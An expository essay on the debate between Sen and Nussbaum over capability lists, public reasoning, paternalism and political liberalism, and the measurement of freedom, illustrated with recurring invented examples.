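Sen published his article on cost-benefit analysis in the same year and journal as Nussbaum's article on tragedy. He shares her view that the parts of a good life are diverse and irreducible, but he is much more willing to put weights on them. He defends the basic idea of adding up benefits and subtracting costs but rejects much of the usual practice. He thinks a government should state its weights openly, since citizens may reasonably want to know why it chose one project over another, and might reject the decision if they knew the reasons.

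Sen's weights do not have to come from what people would pay. They can be ranges, which may let residents rank some plans but not others. If the residents in the example agree only that a point of health is worth between two and four points of education, they can already choose the clinic. If they agree only that it is worth between one and two, they can't decide yet. Sen also treats weights as provisional, so residents who began with equal weights might change them after seeing that the result left Nadia ill.

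Sen thinks that analysts who insist on exact figures often leave out whatever they can't measure precisely. Opponents of the Narmada Dam in India, which would bring water to many people and flood the homes of many others, complained that the planners had neglected "human costs". Sen would include such costs, and violations of rights as well, by giving them rough weights. Nussbaum calls the loss of the vote a different kind of cost, but Sen can count it with the other costs and give it a heavy weight.

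Sen also expects weights to change with the amounts involved, which comes close to giving Nussbaum's result. The clinic adds two points below the thresholds and two above them, while the classes add six points above them. If a point below a threshold counts three times as much as one above, the clinic scores 8 and the classes score 6. But if the college could also teach ten more people, raising each from 5 to 7, the classes would score 26 and the clinic would still score 8. Nussbaum would choose the clinic however many people the college could teach.

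Which of them is right seems to depend on the capability. If the right to vote had only a finite weight, a large enough saving for everyone else would justify taking it away from Omar, so Nussbaum's refusal to trade it is convincing. A government can also let everyone vote at a limited cost, so it can afford to follow her rule. The cost of medical care has no such limit. A health service that gave shortfalls a heavy but finite weight would pay for Nadia's treatment, but would not spend its whole budget on a few more days of life for one patient.

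## Should there be one list, and who should write it?

Anyone who refuses to trade away Omar's vote, however much other people would gain, has to say which of his other freedoms deserve the same protection. Nussbaum answers with her ten central capabilities. Sen has always refused to commit to such a list, and she thinks that without one he cannot say what justice requires. They argued about this in *Feminist Economics*, where she published "Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements" in 2003 and he replied in 2004.

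### Nussbaum's argument that freedom is too vague a goal

In that article, Nussbaum accepts most of Sen's arguments about income, satisfaction and primary goods. But a comparison of capabilities can show that Kerala has better schools than Bihar without showing whether either state provides the schooling it owes its citizens. Sen also argues that people who value equality should care about equality of capability, but he never says how much equality a society should aim for. Nussbaum thinks the answer depends on the capability. Citizens should have equal voting rights, but it would be ludicrous for a government to worry whether everyone can play basketball.

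Nussbaum's main target is *Development as Freedom* (1999), in which Sen describes capabilities as kinds of freedom and writes as if freedom were good in general. She objects that freedoms conflict. Suppose Ruth owns a dye works on a river where Omar fishes. If the law lets her pour waste into the river, he loses the freedom to fish there, and if the law forbids it, she loses the freedom to pollute. The goal of promoting freedom does not settle which law is better. Nussbaum gives similar examples, such as landowners' freedom to keep their estates, which conflicts with land reform. The problem is general, because one person is free to do something only if other people are not free to stop them.

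Conflicts alone don't make a goal incoherent. A city that wants more housing may have to demolish some houses to build others, and it can still count the houses. But nobody can count freedoms this way. Ruth's freedom to pollute is one freedom if we describe it as pouring waste into the river, and several if we list each chemical separately. Nussbaum's point is that someone has to decide which freedoms to distinguish and how much each matters.

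Nussbaum adds that some freedoms are trivial, like riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad. In most societies, husbands have had the legal freedom to have sex with their wives without consent, and in 2003 she reported that about half of the American states still did not treat this as genuine rape. Men have also defended sexual harassment at work in the name of liberty, and rules against harassment do restrict what men may do. Nussbaum replies that women can't have justice unless the law restricts men's freedom in these ways, which would be harder for a feminist to argue if she praised freedom in general.

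Nussbaum concludes that any society that wants equality, or even a decent minimum for everyone, has to sort freedoms into those it guarantees, those it can leave unprotected and those it should restrict. Sen already does some of this when he writes about health, education, political liberty and the free choice of work as if they mattered everywhere, and he helped choose the measures in the Human Development Reports. Nussbaum thinks he is in effect making a list, and that the only remaining question is what to put on it.

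### The exchange at Bielefeld

Sen had answered an early version of this argument in July 2001, when Nussbaum presented it at a conference on his work in Bielefeld, Germany. He said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to a man's strength, which is good to have even though some men use it to beat women.

Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms include an injustice in their definition. Her examples are a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty, an employer's freedom to discriminate by race or sex, and the freedom to hang out a sign saying "No Blacks here". She thinks it is absurd to call these freedoms good in themselves and bad only in how people use them.

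Whether Sen or Nussbaum is right depends on how one describes the freedom. A shopkeeper who is free to hang out signs can use them to advertise bread or to turn away black customers. Described this way, his freedom is like strength, a good thing that he can abuse. But the freedom to hang out a sign that turns away black customers has no other use. Legislators can forbid this sign and still allow others, so they need to know which specific freedoms are worth protecting. Sen's comparison with strength doesn't help them decide this, and Nussbaum has the stronger argument here.

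Sen has a better reply in his own definition of capability, which is usually the freedom to live in ways that people have reason to value. Nobody has good reason to value turning customers away because of their race, so the freedom to do so would not count in its own right. But to apply the definition, someone has to judge what people have reason to value, and Nussbaum's list is an attempt to make that judgment. Sen agrees that somebody must make it. In Bielefeld he said that his concern was respect for democratic deliberation, not cultural pluralism.

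### Sen's case for public reasoning

In his published reply, *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) warned against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list. He gave the argument at greater length in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen 2005). He objected to a single list that theorists choose in advance, without public discussion, and then treat as complete. He did not object to listing capabilities, and had often done so himself.

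One argument against a single list is that people use lists for different purposes. When Haq asked Sen in 1989 to help him develop an index of human development, they needed a very short list of capabilities for which statistics were available. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze used other lists in their books on hunger and on India's economy. If one list had to serve every purpose, any capability left off it would have a weight of zero in every exercise.

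Another reason is that conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks internet access has since become important to all Indians. The weights also change. Where people are dying of hunger, food may come first, but where most people are well fed and many lack shelter, housing may deserve more weight.

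People's understanding of what matters also improves. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedoms that earlier writers had hardly recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles and from everyday language that belittles women. A list that nobody could change would have excluded these freedoms.

Sen thinks a claim about human rights or basic capabilities stands if it can survive open and informed public reasoning, whether or not a majority votes for it. If a government imprisons people who demand free speech, the silence of everyone else is not evidence against free speech. He also wants the discussion to include people from other countries. Adam Smith held that people can judge their own feelings only by viewing them from a certain distance, as others would. Sen applies this both to the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban and to the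 death penalty in the United States. He adds that foreigners' criticisms often match those that dissidents are already making at home.

Sen's test of open and informed public debate partly answers another of Nussbaum's complaints. She rejected the suggestion that each nation should justify its own list, because a nation's belief that girls don't need schooling doesn't make it true. Accepting that belief, she wrote, would mean giving in to the kind of subjective preference that Sen had opposed throughout his career. But Sen doesn't have to accept it, because a nation that keeps its women out of the debate has not held the open discussion he asks for. The weakness of his test is that few real debates are fully open and informed, so someone often has to judge which claims would survive one that was. A philosopher who makes that judgment is doing much the same work as Nussbaum.

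### A list that people can change

By 2003 Nussbaum had changed her list, and she expected to change it again in response to criticism. Its general wording leaves the details to each democracy's citizens, legislators and courts. She thinks that philosophers can justify the list to every nation, but that justifying it permits them only to persuade. She accepts military and economic sanctions only in response to the gravest crimes against humanity.

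Nussbaum compares the demands of her list to those of a well-written national constitution. Citizens can amend a constitution, though less easily than an ordinary law, and courts decide what its general phrases require in new situations. In the same way, a government could provide internet access because people now need it for education and politics, without adding an eleventh capability to the list.

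But general wording leaves more undecided. Two councils may agree that everyone should be able to take part in politics, yet one may replace its polling station with postal voting while the other spends the same money on keeping its station open. Under Nussbaum's list, each council has to ask whether its residents can take part, and the answer will depend on local facts, such as whether Omar can rely on the post and whether anyone at home might fill in Ruth's ballot for her.

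Sen's objection about zero weights doesn't apply to Nussbaum's theory either, because a capability left off her list may still matter, even though a just society need not guarantee it. His point about different purposes does apply to one of her claims. In 2003 she also offered her list for comparing quality of life between countries, and such a comparison may need only the few capabilities that statisticians can measure.

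In his 2005 article, Sen calls Nussbaum's use of a list to specify minimal rights extremely useful. He also expects some basic capabilities to appear on every list in every society. These are large concessions, since they suggest that at least part of a list could be universal.

### A framework and the theories built on it

Robeyns thinks much of this debate went wrong because people did not distinguish the general capability approach from particular capability theories. She explains in *Critiques and Debates* that the general approach can't come with one list because people use it for too many purposes. A council deciding who needs help with heating should look at health and housing, while people drafting a constitution should also consider religious freedom. But anyone who develops a particular theory or application has to select some capabilities. So nobody could sensibly provide the list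 for the whole approach that critics wanted from Sen.

Robeyns separates the strong criticism that all capability theories should use one list from weaker criticisms of how Sen leaves the choice open, and names Nussbaum as the clearest defender of the strong one. That seems unfair to Nussbaum's 2003 article, whose main claim is only that Sen has to say which capabilities matter if he wants to use them in a theory of justice. Nussbaum also says that a critic who would remove some of her items could still share the project of defining minimal justice with a list.

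In the same issue of the journal, Robeyns suggested that applied researchers state which capabilities they have chosen and defend their method. She also suggested that they begin with an ideal list and then cut it down to what the data allow, so that readers can see what is missing. These suggestions meet the weaker criticism well, but they don't determine which capabilities a government should guarantee.

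Philosophers can also consult people before they settle a list. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people in England and Israel, and people who worked with them, about Nussbaum's list. They then revised it, adding things that mattered to the people they interviewed, such as being able to do good to others and to understand the law. But Wolff and de-Shalit chose whom to interview and decided what to do with the answers, so this was not public reasoning in Sen's sense.

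### How much of Sen's theory of justice depends on capability

Baujard and Gilardone argue that Sen's theory of justice is not a capability theory. If they are right, he could avoid Nussbaum's demand. They quote a recorded conversation in which he thumped the table and exclaimed, "I'm not a capability theorist!" In their view, he introduced capability as a step in his argument against welfarism. That argument could show that capability is a better measure than utility without showing that it is the best. In the 1979 lecture, he said that his main thesis, that utility and primary goods are an insufficient basis for equality, would still hold if readers rejected his proposal about basic capabilities.

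Baujard and Gilardone argue that public reasoning is the core of Sen's theory. On their reading, he cares most that the people whose lives are being judged take part in deciding how to judge them. They think an expert who decided in advance that only capabilities count could even be going against his theory. If people debated the matter and chose to judge their society by certain freedoms together with a minimum level of utility, this could be compatible with Sen's view. On this reading, a philosopher's list is unnecessary, because Sen describes how people should decide and leaves the content to them.

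Sen's own reason for rejecting the label "capability-based theory of justice" is that people have claims to fair treatment as well as to opportunities. He says that using it for his view is like calling Britain "England". In his example, Natasha decides to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, she loses the opportunity to do what she wants. If they order her to go out, she does what she had already chosen, but they have still violated her freedom. A court that sentences someone without a proper trial also wrongs him, even if a fair trial would have had the same result. Sen thinks that capability describes people's opportunities well but can't deal adequately with the fairness of procedures.

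This rules out any reading in which Sen simply replaces utility with capability. But capability is still a large part of his theory, and in the same article he argues that capabilities should replace primary goods in Rawls's difference principle. That is a positive proposal as well as a criticism of rival measures, so Baujard and Gilardone understate capability's role. Anyone who wants to use the proposal still has to decide which capabilities to compare.

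The disagreement about procedures is also partly over words. Nussbaum's list includes protection from discrimination and from unwarranted searches, which Sen could describe as matters of fair process. Nussbaum could say that an order to go out damages Natasha's capability to move about freely, because she no longer decides where she goes.

### What people need before they can debate

Rutger Claassen, a philosopher at Utrecht, calls Sen's answer the democratic position and Nussbaum's the philosophical position. In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), he defends the philosophical position in general, though not Nussbaum's list. He argues that the democratic position also depends on philosophy, because its defenders need a theory of democracy to judge which debates are fair.

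Suppose a village of 50 men and 50 women holds a meeting to decide whether its basic guarantees should include safety from violence at home. Forty-five of the women and 15 of the men are in favour, so the proposal would pass by 60 to 40 if everyone voted. But most husbands won't let their wives attend. Only ten women come, nine of whom are in favour, and the proposal fails by 24 to 36. The women most at risk are probably among those who stayed at home.

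Sen would rightly say that this was not an open discussion. But to say what was wrong with it, he has to name some capabilities that the women lacked, such as being able to leave the house and to speak without fear of a beating. They also needed to know what the meeting would decide, which may have required them to read. Claassen calls this a dilemma for the democratic position. Its defenders must either specify what people need to take part as equals, and so write a list before the debate begins, or accept the decisions of meetings like this one.

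Sen writes only a short list because he values people's agency. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, explains that Sen judges development partly by whether it promotes, protects and restores agency, not just by the good or bad things that happen to people. Sen can therefore insist on safety, schooling and free speech as conditions of public reasoning, and leave the remaining capabilities for the public to discuss.

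Arguing for capabilities because people need them to take part in political debate would justify only part of Nussbaum's list. People need some health, education, safety and free time to take part, and they need the others to treat them as equals, but they do not need contact with animals and plants. The argument also gives the wrong reason for helping some people. Sesha cannot take part in a political debate, so a list of what debaters need would include nothing for her own sake. Nussbaum raised a similar objection to Kittay's proposal to add care to Rawls's primary goods, because care would still matter only for what it does for cooperating citizens.

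India's experience suggests that public reasoning can begin before everyone has even the capabilities on the short list. The constitution of 1950 gave every adult the vote when fewer than one Indian in five could read. Indians, including voters who could not read, have argued about schools, caste and the status of women ever since. But the constitution also set the states a goal of providing free schooling for all children within ten years, and schooling did not become an enforceable right until 2010. A country that waited for ideal conditions might never start debating, but leaving those conditions entirely to debate could delay them for a long time.

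Claassen also denies that philosophers who write lists bypass democracy. A philosopher can publish a list as one citizen among others, and it becomes law only if other people adopt it. Nussbaum similarly argues that the demands of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists were justified long before most people accepted them, and that they contributed to public debate by making those demands. Claassen adds that philosophers who try to improve their lists by drawing on real public debates can, ironically, expose themselves to more political criticism, presumably because they then seem to be speaking for the public.

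Claassen is right about publishing a list, but Nussbaum also wants courts to protect its contents, and a court can overrule elected politicians. Defenders of constitutional rights commonly reply that citizens may choose to bind future majorities. That makes the list legitimate in countries that have adopted it, but elsewhere it remains a proposal.

Byskov, who wrote about the dispute as a doctoral student at Utrecht, thinks the contrast between philosophy and democracy has become counterproductive for people trying to apply the approach. He thinks Claassen's side overestimates how much philosophical theory these people need, while Sen's side could learn from questions that philosophers raise. He would like philosophers to help strengthen democratic procedures. In the village, that might mean explaining why the meeting should be held again in a place where the women can speak safely, and leaving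 the decision to them.

### When a fair debate rejects part of the list

Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about what a fair debate can decide. Suppose everyone in a country can read, speak safely and find time for politics. They debate for a year, with critics from abroad taking part, and most conclude that their government has no duty to give people contact with animals and plants.

Sen writes that the force of a human rights claim would be seriously undermined if it were unlikely to survive open public scrutiny. He would therefore take the result as a strong reason to leave this capability off the country's list. Nussbaum would consider the arguments people had given and might change her list if one convinced her. But she would not take the result alone to show that she was wrong, and if she found no good argument behind it, she would still say the country fell short of full justice.

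Sen's view is more attractive in this case, because thoughtful people disagree about whether justice requires contact with nature. It is less attractive if the same country decides that the law should not protect wives from violent husbands. Sen would probably suspect that the debate had been unfair in some unnoticed way. If he still suspected this after every check had failed to support it, he would be relying on a conviction that wives are entitled to safety whatever the public concludes, which is what Nussbaum thinks about all ten capabilities.

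## Does a list of capabilities respect people's own views of the good?

Nussbaum would still say that people are entitled to play and to contact with animals even if a fair public debate had concluded otherwise. Critics say that she is imposing her own idea of a good life, and some say the same of Sen. Their complaint conflates two ideas. *Paternalism* means steering or overriding people's choices for their own good. *Perfectionism*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), means basing ethics or politics on an objective account of what is good. A government that taxes Omar to subsidise opera because it thinks opera improves people is perfectionist, even if it never makes him attend. A government that makes him wear a seat belt because he wants to live but keeps forgetting to put it on is paternalistic, but it relies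 on no ideal except his own.

### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen cares about the freedom to live in ways that people "have reason to value", and the economist Robert Sugden asked in 2006 why anyone should need a reason. He compared Sen with Mill, since both think that freedom is part of well-being and recognize that people's desires can shrink to fit their circumstances. Sen looks to democratic debate for a shared judgment about what it is rational to want, but Sugden prefers Mill's answer, which is to give everyone a fair share of resources and let them act on whatever they desire.

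Suppose Omar spends his evenings at a games hall, and his neighbours conclude after a long debate that nobody has good reason to value computer games. If the council then closes the hall to pay for a choir, Omar loses nothing that counts under Sen's definition. An economist who asked what Omar would pay to keep the hall would at least record a loss. Other economists, including Ken Binmore and Richard Layard, have also called Sen's position paternalistic.

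Mozaffar Qizilbash replies in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) that the objection succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen, which Sen himself rejects because it leaves too little room for liberty. Sen has always held that some choices belong to the person concerned, such as the colour of your own walls, and he could say the same of Omar's evenings. Qizilbash adds that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have if they harm nobody else. These replies are reasons not to ban games, but they don't settle whether the council should spend public money on Omar's hall or on the choir.

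Séverine Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on capabilities cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. A council that builds a library instead of a shrine makes some ways of life easier than others, whatever its reasons.

### Leaving the choice to each person

Nussbaum's first defence is that a government should secure capabilities and let adults decide which of them to use. The Amish can therefore support everyone's right to vote, though compulsory voting would violate their religion. Australia fines people who fail to vote, but its law accepts a religious duty to abstain as an excuse. Nussbaum similarly argues that many people who want freedom of religion would object strongly if the state forced everyone to pray.

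Compulsory schooling for children is still an exception. Even for adults, the defence answers only the objection about compulsion. If the council gives Omar a £40 gym pass, he does not have to use it, but he would still rather have had the £40.

Richard Arneson, who is sympathetic to perfectionism, attacked the defence from the opposite side in "Perfectionism and Politics" (2000). If health and knowledge are good for people, he saw no reason for a government to aim only at giving people the chance to have them. Suppose a council can either open a clinic that Omar will never visit or fund iodised salt that will keep him healthy without any effort. The salt does him more good, even though the clinic gives him an opportunity. Nussbaum prefers opportunities because adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. This is a claim about respect, so Arneson's argument about Omar's good does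 not refute it. But his argument does show that she cannot defend her position by appealing to Omar's good alone.

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, explains why capability theorists seem to waver between capabilities and functionings. They are drawn towards capabilities because they want to avoid paternalism, but towards functionings because they want to avoid the fetishism that Sen found in Rawls, who valued goods instead of what goods do for people. If food matters because it nourishes people, a theorist who cares only about the chance to eat may be repeating Rawls's mistake. Carter thinks capability theorists could remove all paternalism only by valuing freedom as such, whatever it is a freedom to do, and that nothing in the capability approach itself rules this out.

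But Nussbaum would then have to grant some value to a shopkeeper's freedom to turn away black customers. She has good reasons of justice not to, so she must accept that choosing which freedoms to support involves judging what matters in people's lives.

### Political liberalism

Nussbaum's second defence, about the kind of judgment this is, comes from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which asks how citizens who disagree about religion and morality can live under the same principles. Rawls thought that a just state should not base its principles on any one *comprehensive doctrine*, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Political Emotions* defines as any set of deeply held ethical, religious or metaphysical views about the good life. He hoped instead for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different doctrines accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

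Ruth may support freedom of worship because she believes God wants only willing worshippers, and Omar because he thinks there is no God for the state to serve. They don't have to settle which of them is right. Their agreement is also firmer than a truce, which either side might break as soon as it grew strong enough. Nussbaum finds a precedent in the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, whom she counts among the framers of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He held that people with opposed theories could still agree in practice on a list of rights, and he liked to tell of a colleague who said that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why.

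Nussbaum presents her ten capabilities as a "module", a word she borrows from Rawls for something that citizens can fit into their own beliefs in different ways. She therefore wants the list to be short and independent of any theory of the soul or of human nature.

For Nussbaum, the list also must not depend on an ideal of the free, self-directing life. In *Perfectionist Liberalism* (2011), she uses that name for views that base political principles on a controversial account of the good life. She cites Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz, for whom the central value is autonomy, a person's power to direct their own life. Mill held a similar view, and in *On Liberty* he was scathing about Calvinists, who, he said, thought obedience was the whole of human goodness. Nussbaum expects that a state run on Mill's principles would leave Calvinists their civil liberties but design its schools to discourage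 their way of life. She thinks this would treat them as lesser citizens, much as an official church can insult people of other faiths without persecuting anyone.

Nussbaum's theory lets a woman choose a life of obedience, as long as she has basic opportunities and can leave. A Catholic can accept the list without rejecting her Church's authority. A woman who believes that women should live in seclusion can support the ten capabilities for all women while using few of them herself. Nussbaum also argues that respecting different ways of life requires insisting on freedom of religion, speech and association for everyone, because people can't live by their own beliefs without them. She suspects that governments that cite their culture to justify neglecting girls' health and schooling are often denying those girls the chance to find out how they want to live.

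In a note to *Economics still needs philosophy*, Nussbaum writes that Sen "probably does not agree" with this defence and may favour a comprehensive doctrine of agency and choice like Raz's.

### Is Nussbaum's theory politically liberal?

Linda Barclay (2003), in *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?*, was unconvinced that Rawls's later liberalism described Nussbaum's view. Nussbaum replied in the same issue of the journal with "Political Liberalism and Respect". She argued that respect for persons requires a state to leave its citizens' religions and philosophies alone, but does not require it to be neutral about whether citizens are equals.

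The hardest item to fit into this defence is practical reason, which for Nussbaum includes the ability to "engage in critical reflection about the planning of one's life". She also wants it to shape how people enjoy all the other capabilities. A believer who regards such reflection as a temptation may think this sounds much like the ideal of autonomy that Nussbaum rejects. Nussbaum can reply that practical reason is only a capability, so a girl may learn to reflect and then decide to obey. But people can learn to reflect only by doing it, so a girl who has spent ten years at school comparing ways of life has already exercised the capability, and may no longer be able to take her parents' way of life for granted.

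In 1972 Amish parents persuaded the US Supreme Court to let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when most are about fourteen, arguing that high school would draw them away from the community. Rawls wanted children in such religious groups to learn about their rights as citizens and to be able to support themselves, and he accepted with regret that this might in practice move them towards a liberal outlook. Nussbaum has to accept this too. A political liberal can promise Amish parents that the state will not call their way of life inferior, but fewer of their children may stay.

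The answer also depends on who has to join the consensus. Rawls looked for agreement only among "reasonable" people, and Nussbaum noticed that this could mean either people who are willing to treat others as equals or people whose beliefs also meet some intellectual standard. She prefers the first, purely ethical meaning. If Omar plans his life by astrology but treats his neighbours as equals, a political liberal who calls him unreasonable insults him in the way she wanted to avoid. Steven Wall discusses the distinction in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014) because respect for persons is supposed to separate political liberals from perfectionist ones.

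This generous definition brings more people into the discussion, and some of them may reject items on Nussbaum's list. Johnson (2014) argues in the doctoral thesis *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?* that people can meet her ethical standard and still object, because supporting practical reason can mean supporting ways of living that they think immoral. Nussbaum sometimes answers such critics by reinterpreting their traditions to fit the capabilities. Johnson finds this dangerously paternalistic because it amounts to telling people what their own religion means.

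Johnson concludes that Nussbaum must either cut the list down to what all reasonable people could accept, or apply the full list only to people who can accept it. He would rather she gave up political liberalism. She could then defend the capabilities as basic moral entitlements, whether or not people endorse them, and introduce them with tact and patience where traditions differ. Robeyns holds that capability theorists need not be political liberals, so Nussbaum could give up political liberalism without leaving the capability approach.

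The choice may be less stark than Johnson suggests, because the ten items are not equally controversial. Nussbaum can reasonably hope for a consensus on health, safety from violence and the vote, and Clark's findings in South Africa give some support to this. She has much less reason to hope for one on contact with other species. If she kept strictly to political liberalism, she would probably have to accept a shorter list.

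She would also have to say less about adaptive preferences. Terlazzo finds that Nussbaum's account of them is still perfectionist, although the rest of her theory has moved towards political liberalism. Nussbaum can call Jayamma's contentment with carrying bricks a distortion only by relying on a view of what is good for Jayamma. She could say instead that the kiln owes women the same chance of promotion as men, which people can accept without a view on how Jayamma ought to feel.

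### Whose voices the list reflects

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, doubted that the list came from the people it was meant to help. In "Poverty, Well-Being, and Gender" (2003), she argued that Nussbaum's picture of a fully human life was highly intellectual and owed much more to Aristotle than to close knowledge of poor women's lives. Nussbaum built much of *Women and Human Development* around the life stories of two women, Vasanti and Jayamma, which are too few to show what millions of women value.

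Nussbaum replied in 2004 that she had drawn on leading Indian feminists who were both scholars and activists. She had also said that discussions in India led her to change the list, particularly on bodily integrity. But she has never claimed that interviews justify the list. In *Creating Capabilities* she says that her arguments also rest on abstract ideas such as dignity, and that they support some capabilities that Vasanti might not have defended. If that is right, Okin's criticism does not affect the argument from dignity. It counts more against the hope of a consensus, which is partly a prediction about what people like Vasanti would accept.

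Alison Jaggar makes a more fundamental criticism, about how Nussbaum handles disagreement. In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), she asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority. Nussbaum tests the list against people's considered judgments and gives some weight to what they want when they are well informed and not intimidated, but she also decides whose wants meet those conditions. If a woman in Gujarat tells her that play is unimportant, Nussbaum can attribute the answer to a lifetime of overwork and not count it against the list, even though she would have counted the opposite answer in its favour.

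The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that Jaggar also faults Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. A woman who depends on an organisation for her loan may hesitate to contradict a foreign professor whom its staff have brought to meet her. Nussbaum has revised the list in response to criticism, but Jaggar's point is that the person who wrote the list also judges the objections to it. Sen's public reasoning is better protected against this problem.

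Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, finds three methods in her work: interpreting how people understand themselves as human, looking for features that every human life has, and seeking an overlapping consensus. He doubts that they lead to liberal principles. People in many societies have understood themselves through rank and obedience, for instance, so an honest interpreter might produce a list that gives men and women different entitlements. Nussbaum rules this out because she already holds that everyone has equal dignity, which is a good moral premise but not one she derives from interpreting how people see themselves.

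### Sen's ideal of the reflective citizen

Sen avoids these troubles if his procedure favours no particular way of life, but Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that it does favour one. She distinguishes the public side of Sen's procedure, such as elections and a free press, from a personal side, in which people examine their own values by talking with others. Sen thinks they need to do this because each of them sees the world from one position. A rich person may misjudge how hard poverty is, just as the sun and the moon look the same size from the earth.

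According to Jansson, a woman has "reason to value" something if she would endorse it after this kind of scrutiny. So Sen has decided before any debate that people should think critically and direct their own lives. Some people instead decide what to value by following a grandmother, a tribal leader or a holy book, and Sen's test excludes these methods.

Sen might reply that he holds only a formal account of autonomy, which concerns how people reach their values, not what they value. On one such account, which Sen cites, a smoker is autonomous if he wants to smoke and, on reflection, wants to have that desire. But a prisoner could pass this test by sincerely coming to admire his jailers. Sen worries about people who adapt to deprivation, so he needs to exclude such cases. He can do so only by adding that some conditions, such as slavery, are incompatible with autonomy, which brings in a view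 about how people should live. Jansson concludes that Sen can't reject perfectionism, though she thinks he could admit this without making his theory less attractive.

Nussbaum is right that Sen's procedure is not neutral, but a rule for how citizens make public decisions need not be an ideal for their whole lives. A judge who tells jurors to weigh the evidence and ignore their relatives' opinions of the accused is not telling them to be sceptical in everything they do. Sen could likewise ask people to give reasons when they decide what the council should fund, and let them follow a holy book at home. It is less clear that he would be content with that, since he values agency so highly.

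Sen may not want neutrality. Lowry's *Beyond Equality of What* argues that Sen's approach conflicts with Rawls's version of neutrality and that it welcomes public debate about well-being and the good life. Brooks's *Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* would reconcile Sen's approach with Rawls's by treating capabilities as Sen does, as an improved version of Rawls's primary goods, and using Nussbaum's conception of capabilities to answer Rawls's objections.

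### The value judgements in prices

Economists who distrust lists often prefer to weigh goods by their market prices, because prices come from what people choose to buy. But prices also depend on who has money. Suppose a town has 100 music lessons and 1,000 loaves for sale each week. Ruth and her rich neighbours have £900 between them, and spend half on lessons and half on bread. Omar and his poor neighbours have £100 between them, and spend it all on bread. With £450 spent on lessons and £550 on bread, a lesson costs £4.50 and a loaf 55p. If the town council uses these prices to choose between providing 10 more lessons and 50 more loaves, it will choose the lessons, which are worth £45 against £27.50 for the bread.

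Suppose each group had £500 and divided its spending as before. A lesson would cost £2.50 and a loaf 75p, so the ten lessons would be worth £25 and the loaves £37.50. The council would choose the bread, even though nobody's tastes had changed. By using the first set of prices, it accepted the existing division of income as the right basis for deciding what matters. Prices also leave out anything that nobody sells, such as the vote or the care a daughter gives her father at home.

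The council could correct the prices by giving more weight to a poor household's pounds, but it would have to decide how much more. That is also a value judgement, but unlike Nussbaum's, it concerns how much each person's wants should count, and it leaves Omar to decide whether he wants bread, music or an evening at the games hall.

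## Can capabilities be measured and compared?

Economists can look up prices, but nobody publishes a table of what each person is able to do. Robert Sugden (1993) reviewed Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* in *Welfare, Resources, and Capabilities* and doubted that economists could put its ideas to work. In a passage that Robeyns quotes in *Critiques and Debates*, he asks "how far Sen's framework is operational", since Sen treats a great many functionings as relevant, reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and nobody had settled how to value a set of options. Economists can get an answer from real income or cost-benefit analysis, whatever the faults of those methods.

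Robeyns thinks critics like Sugden wanted a formula that would rank every option, which is more than Sen promised. But even someone who accepts an incomplete ranking has to say when one person's capability set offers more than another's.

### Counting options

This is easy when one set contains the other, as Ruth's did while the buses had steps. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule that would rank any two sets by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out and names. In plain words, they are:

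- **Anonymity:** two people who have only one option each are equally free, whatever the options are.
- **Monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** if two sets both gain the same new option, or both lose it, the ranking between them stays the same.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that counting the options is the only rule for ranking sets of options by freedom of choice that satisfies three reasonable-sounding axioms. Suppose Ruth can get to work by bus or by bicycle. Omar can take a taxi he can barely afford, push his wheelchair over two miles of kerbs, or ask a neighbour to carry him. Under this rule, Omar has more freedom than Ruth because he has three options and she has two.

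1. By anonymity, the bus alone offers as much freedom as the taxi alone. Add the bicycle to both. By independence, {bus, bicycle} offers as much as {taxi, bicycle}.
2. The bicycle alone offers as much freedom as the kerbs alone. Add the taxi to both, and {taxi, bicycle} offers as much as {taxi, kerbs}.
3. So Ruth's set, {bus, bicycle}, offers as much as {taxi, kerbs}.
4. By monotonicity, {kerbs, neighbour} offers more than {kerbs}. Add the taxi to both, and {taxi, kerbs, neighbour} offers more than {taxi, kerbs}.
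5. So Omar is freer than Ruth.

Pattanaik and Xu called this rule "naive" and did not recommend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than the chance to vote. Freedom can also increase when an option disappears. When a government eradicates malaria, residents lose the option of living with malaria but gain freedom in Sen's sense.

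Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find which one causes the problem. If a second option need not add freedom, the only rules left are counting options and treating all sets as equal. If new options may also turn a strict ranking into a tie, the remaining rules count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. With a ceiling of two, Omar and Ruth are equally free. But none of these rules ranks Ruth above Omar, so the main problem is anonymity, under which the difference between a bus and two miles of kerbs doesn't count.

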